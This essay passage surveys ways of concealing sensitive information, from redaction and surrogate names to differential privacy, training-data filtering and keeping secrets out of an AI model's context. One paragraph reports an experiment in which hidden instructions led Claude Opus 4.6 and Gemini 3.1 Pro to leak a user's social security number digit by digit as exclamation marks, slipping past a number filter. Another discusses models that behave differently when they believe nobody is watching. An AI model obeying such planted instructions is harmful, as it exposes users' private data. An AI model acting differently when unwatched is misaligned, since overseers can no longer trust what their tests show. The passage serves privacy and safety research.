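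The problem is worse in ordinary prose. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose divorce is secret. Software that removes mentions of divorce may leave in her custody battle, which implies the divorce. A filter can miss even well-defined information, such as a social security number written partly in words. What counts as sensitive also changes over time. The findings of the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, were secret while journalists worked on them and public afterwards, but the identity of the journalists' sources may need protection indefinitely.

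### Fixed-size marks and realistic substitutes

Making every redaction mark the same size is one of the easiest improvements. It removes the clue from the mark's width, provided the censor also lays out the line again so that the neighbouring letters don't preserve the old spacing. It doesn't remove clues in the surviving text.

A small test suggests that length matters for substitute text as well. In *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization*, Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had language models replace identifying phrases in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. One simple method always filled in three tokens, and another filled in as many as the original phrase had. Four of the researchers checked 40 sentences for signs of the original. They judged all 40 anonymous with the fixed length, but only 36 with the matching length. This is weak evidence because there were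 so few sentences and the researchers did the judging themselves.

Even a perfect mark exposes the censor's mistakes. If software replaces 95 of 100 names in a set of medical notes with "[NAME]", the five names it missed must be real. Replacing the 95 with invented names instead leaves the reader with 100 names, each with only a 5% chance of being real. Researchers call this substitution "hiding in plain sight".

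Carrell, Malin and colleagues tried this on 81 clinical notes in *Hiding in plain sight* (2012). Two people trained to extract information from medical records and an informatics specialist read the notes. About 90% of the missed identifiers were effectively concealed. If that holds generally, software that finds 95% of identifiers would in effect protect 99.5%, because readers would recognise only one in ten of the remaining 5%.

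Software still misses enough names for this to matter. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* describes a tool that found 92% of 7,464 names and missed about 600. Hospitals also use substitutes routinely. Stanford's system replaces names, places and addresses, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*. When that paper was written, the invented names matched a patient's gender but not their ethnicity, so a reader who knew a patient's background might have been able to spot some of them.

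### How substitutes fail

Most systems that replace patients' real names use one invented name per patient throughout a document. If the software changes "Garcia" to "Jones" nine times and misses it once, the remaining "Garcia" stands out as the real name. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) describes software that instead picks a new invented name about half the time and otherwise repeats the last one. A missed "Garcia" then appears among several other names that also occur once or twice.

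A document counted as leaking if the software had missed an identifier more often than it had repeated any one substitute. When the software missed 0.1% of identifiers, the new method cut the share of leaking documents from 27.1% to 0.1%. At a higher miss rate, the share fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%. The drawback is that the patient's name keeps changing within the text. Modern software extracted medical information from such text about as well as from consistent text, but older software sometimes did worse.

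A reader can also search for the real names with software, by training a name detector on part of the released notes and running it on the rest. Any name the detector misses is more likely to be real, because the hospital's software probably missed that kind of name too. Osborne and colleagues cite an estimate that machine learning could expose two-thirds of the identifiers missed in de-identification.

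Replacing names doesn't reliably hide who a text describes. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment by Patsakis and Lykousas that used short descriptions of 20 celebrities. GPT-3 matched 72.6% of the original descriptions to the right person. After the researchers replaced names and other identifiers, it matched none with the first prompt but 69.4% with an improved one. Celebrities are much easier to recognise than ordinary patients, but GPT-3 is far weaker than the models available now.

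### Decoys

Substitutes hide a few real names among many false ones, and decoys hide a whole message among false ones. Juels and Ristenpart, in *Honey Encryption* (2014), applied this to files protected by weak passwords. Someone who steals such a file can try every likely password. Ordinarily, a wrong password produces gibberish, so the thief can recognize the right one when the result makes sense. With honey encryption, wrong passwords produce plausible false messages.

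Suppose a four-digit PIN protects someone's date of birth, and every wrong PIN produces a false date. A thief who tries all 10,000 PINs gets 10,000 believable dates and no sign of which is right. This works only if the false dates are distributed like real ones. If they were spread evenly between the years 1000 and 3000, the thief could discard nearly all of them.

The protection also fails if the thief already knows what some of the messages say. *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security* proves that an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows a few messages can always recover the others by finding the password that decrypts all the known ones correctly.

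A censor could hide a supplier's name among decoys by circulating five versions of a report, each naming a different supplier. A reader who finds the versions equally plausible has a 20% chance of picking the true one. If the reader searches the web and finds that two of the suppliers had closed before the report was written, the chance rises to 33%. Each decoy has to pass every check that the true version would pass, and a more capable reader can make more checks. Soares's argument about deceiving a superintelligence concerns an extreme case of this difficulty.

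### Randomized response

Another approach is to add a known amount of randomness to the answers, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020) describes a version in which people are asked whether they have ever stolen. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss a second coin and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

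Someone who has stolen says "yes" with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, and someone who hasn't says it with probability ¼. Every answer is therefore true three-quarters of the time, and the likelihood ratio of a "yes" is

¾ / ¼ = 3

The ratio for a "no" is also 3, in the other direction. If 20% of people have stolen, a "yes" raises the probability that a particular person has stolen from 20% to 43%, and a "no" lowers it to 8%. Anyone who says "yes" can plausibly attribute the answer to the coin. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) shows that, in general, if answers are true with probability p, the ratio is p/(1 − p).

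The survey still works because the researcher knows the probabilities used to randomize the answers. If a share θ of the population has stolen, the expected share of "yes" answers is ¼ + θ/2. When 350 of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate of θ is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20%.

But the coins make the estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had answered truthfully without them. To get the same precision, the researcher would need nearly six times as many people. In practice the coin method's disadvantage is smaller, because many people lie when they have no such protection.

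### Differential privacy

The survey keeps the likelihood ratio at or below a chosen limit, and differential privacy applies the same idea to any calculation on personal data. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, worked out how much random noise to add to a database's answers. A calculation A is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

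P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S)

The likelihood ratio cannot exceed e^ε. If ε is 0, the ratio is always 1, which is the equal-likelihood condition for that record. The survey with two coins has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) points out that, by Bayes' rule, this limit also applies to the reader's conclusions, whatever they believed beforehand. It also notes that Google's Chrome browser has used a method based on randomized response to detect security problems.

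The guarantee weakens with repetition. If someone answers the same question four times, tossing new coins each time, four "yes" answers have a combined likelihood ratio of 3⁴, or 81. Keeping the overall limit low requires much more noise in each answer.

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) gives a striking example of the cost. It analyses a rule that responds to whistleblowers' reports but acts at random with probability p, so that an observer can't easily tell from the actions whether anyone made a report. Over T steps, changing a report alters the probability of any set of actions by at most

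1 − p^T

To keep this limit to 10 percentage points, p has to be 90% for a single step and about 99% for ten steps, and at 99% the reports hardly affect anything. The real leak may be smaller, since the formula gives an upper limit, but guaranteeing that it stays within 10 points takes this much randomness.

### What differential privacy leaves out

The definition protects one record, but a secret may appear in many. If a fact appears in the records of k people, the guarantee for it weakens from ε to kε. If four people mention a fact and ε = ln 3, the limit on the likelihood ratio is again 81. Yet Brown and colleagues point out that sharing a secret with more people doesn't make it less sensitive. For example, more than 300 journalists kept quiet about the Panama Papers for over a year.

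A record also doesn't always belong to the person it describes. Brown and colleagues found an email in which an employee of the energy company Enron sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She could not have protected herself by withholding her own data, because her husband wrote the email.

A system can therefore satisfy the definition and still protect people poorly, depending on the value of ε and on whether a "record" is a sentence, a document or everything a person wrote. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, gives advice on judging claims of differential privacy.

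Differential privacy has been used to train language models since at least 2017. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) protected everything a single user had written and reported no significant loss of accuracy, given a large enough data set. The aim was for the model to learn patterns common to many users without memorising what any one of them typed. The method therefore suits private details but is of little use for hiding hazardous knowledge, because a laboratory technique described in thousands of documents is a common pattern that the model is meant to learn.

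Redaction can also aim at a low ε. In *Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction*, Gusain and Leith (2025) start with two sets of sentences, one about a sensitive subject and one about harmless matters. They remove words from both until a program that measures sentence meaning can hardly tell the sets apart. Their method brought the estimated ε close to zero by removing 20% to 30% of the words, while an earlier method had to remove almost 80%. An ε of 0.01 would limit the likelihood ratio to 1.01.

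They acknowledge that this is an estimate, not a guarantee, because nobody can calculate the true difference between two bodies of realistic text. They also trained the method to reduce the same kind of difference they then measured, so a reader who looks at something else might still tell the two sets apart.

### Hiding a subject from a model in training

One way for a developer to keep a subject from a model is a broad topic filter, which withholds a category fixed in advance. Suppose a field includes 200 techniques and one of them is dangerous. If the developer removes only that one, a model that notices the gap can identify the technique the developer was worried about. If the developer removes the whole field, the gap fits all 200 equally well, and the model would need another 7.6 bits of information to pick out the right one.

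Widening the filter from one technique to its whole field also removes 199 harmless techniques. The model then has less related text from which to work out the hidden technique, but the withholding is harder to conceal, because a missing field is easier to notice than a missing technique. The filtering studies by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues measured what models still knew, which tests how well the content was hidden.

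A developer could disguise the removal of dangerous subjects from training data by also removing harmless subjects at random, much like redacting harmless records to hide which ones are sensitive. The developer would have to remove whole subjects, because the facts in randomly deleted documents usually appear in other documents and the model would still learn them. If the developer removed five dangerous subjects and 95 harmless ones, only 5% of the resulting gaps would concern dangerous subjects.

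If a developer removes harmless subjects from a model's training data to disguise the removal of dangerous ones, the model might still guess which are which. Someone who found that they knew nothing about either nerve agents or medieval weaving would have little doubt which gap the developer cared about. The disguise works better if the harmless subjects also look dangerous, as neighbouring areas of chemistry do, but removing those loses more useful knowledge.

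Substitution is easier for names than for facts. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* showed that readers could exploit numerical representations of words learned from doctors' notes, and recommended replacing identifiers instead of deleting them. Madaan and colleagues trained language models on court documents in which identifying phrases had been replaced, then tested them on the original text. Their substitutes kept the data more useful than other ways of filling the gaps or adding noise to the words. About 93% of the identifying phrases in their main data set were indirect, such as nationalities, so deleting all of those would leave many gaps in the text.

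Replacing the facts themselves is riskier, because false text may still familiarise a model with the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that their rewritten biology papers had this effect.

### Keeping a secret out of the context window

When the model holds the secret and an outsider is trying to learn it, the equal-likelihood condition applies to the model's replies. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence would have to make those replies nearly independent of the secret. If the secret is a short number, a developer might do this by training the model to mention it as often as any other number, which would remove the trace left by suppression. If the secret is expressed in ordinary language, nobody can list everything the replies would have to be independent of.

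Ordinary training seems to make the problem worse. In the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think, the observer's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before the later stages of training to 1.37 bits after them. An observer with no information about the secret would have 6.64 bits of uncertainty.

The alternative is to keep the secret out of the context window. If an assistant has to fill in a form with the user's passport number, the model can write a placeholder, and other software can replace it with the number afterwards. The model never receives the number, so the text it writes can't depend on the number. This meets the condition exactly, without any special training.

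Fairoze and colleagues give a good reason to conceal information this carefully. They put a random nine-digit social security number in a personal assistant's files and sent the assistant hidden instructions to reveal each digit as a number of exclamation marks. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the first digit in 68 of 70 trials and the other eight in 52 of those 68. Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed the first digit in 62 trials and the rest in 29 of those. Neither model revealed the number when asked for it directly. A filter that looks for nine-digit numbers might have stopped Claude, which also wrote out the number in 69 trials, but it would have missed Gemini because Gemini never wrote the number out.

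Leaving the secret out works only when the model can do the task without it. An assistant can book a flight while software fills in the passport number, but it can't warn that a medicine is dangerous for a pregnant patient if the pregnancy is left out. The passport number is still exposed to the model if the completed form goes back into the context window for checking.

### What the designs cost

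The evidence for these designs comes from quite different settings, so the proofs and percentages don't all carry over to language models:

| Design | Main cost | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable rule | Refuses harmless questions | Proofs about databases |
| Whole category withheld | Loses the harmless items in it | What language models know after filtering |
| Fixed-size marks | Very little | Width measurements, and a small test of substitute text |
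| Realistic substitutes | Puts false details in the text | Human readers, and models trained on altered text |
| Decoy messages | Spreads false information | Proofs about encrypted messages |
| Differential privacy | Makes results less accurate | Proofs, and language models trained with it |
| Secret kept out of context | Model can't reason with it | Follows from the design, if the secret never enters |

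Lost information is the easiest drawback to measure. In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, the method that hid the most sensitive facts kept only 38% of the harmless ones.

False information can do more harm than missing information. An invented surname seldom matters, although it might belong to a real patient. Farrow, Wilde and colleagues studied that risk in Scottish records and found it minimal (*Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data*, 2022). An invented dose or diagnosis is more dangerous. A careful reader who finds one in a document can at least check it against other sources, but a model trained on it may repeat it to users who have nothing to do with the secret, with no record of where it came from.

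False text can also damage trust in the true text around it. If a reader knows that one statement in 20 is a decoy but can't tell which, and an argument relies on ten of the statements, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are true. A model that discovers false text in its training data would have reason to doubt its developer's other statements, including true ones about safety.

Good concealment also makes auditing harder. An inspector who finds a gap can't tell whether it hides a real secret, provides cover for one or is a mistake. Random cover is particularly easy to abuse, because an official who wants to hide an embarrassing document can claim it was selected at random. The concealer can keep a sealed list of every change and the reason for it, but then the list needs protection, as the FBI found with its search slips.

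### Announcing the gap

Most of these drawbacks come from trying to hide more than the content. A censor who accepts that readers will know which records are redacted can keep harmless redactions at 19. Hiding that as well, by redacting at equal rates, takes 836 more. If the purpose is to keep patients' names or weapons instructions from a reader, the extra concealment is usually not worthwhile.

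Marking an omission openly also helps an honest reader. Min and colleagues found that models often answer "no" about things an incomplete list doesn't mention. A mark or a note about what the list leaves out gives a model a chance to answer "unknown". An inspector can count the marks and ask about them. Developers can disclose a filter's general subject without publishing the documents it removed.

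The announcement itself can meet the equal-likelihood condition. The software by Osborne and colleagues puts a notice at the top of each file that synthetic text has replaced the personal information in it. If a hospital puts that notice on every file, including those that never contained a name, readers will know that the hospital alters records, but the notice won't help them tell whether it altered a particular file.

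An announcement is less useful when the concealer also needs to hide that anything is being withheld, as in a test of how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. A developer could tell the model before every task that the task may be a test, so that the notice wouldn't be evidence of one. But the model would then always have a reason to behave as if it were being watched, and the developer still wouldn't learn what it does when it is sure that nobody is watching.
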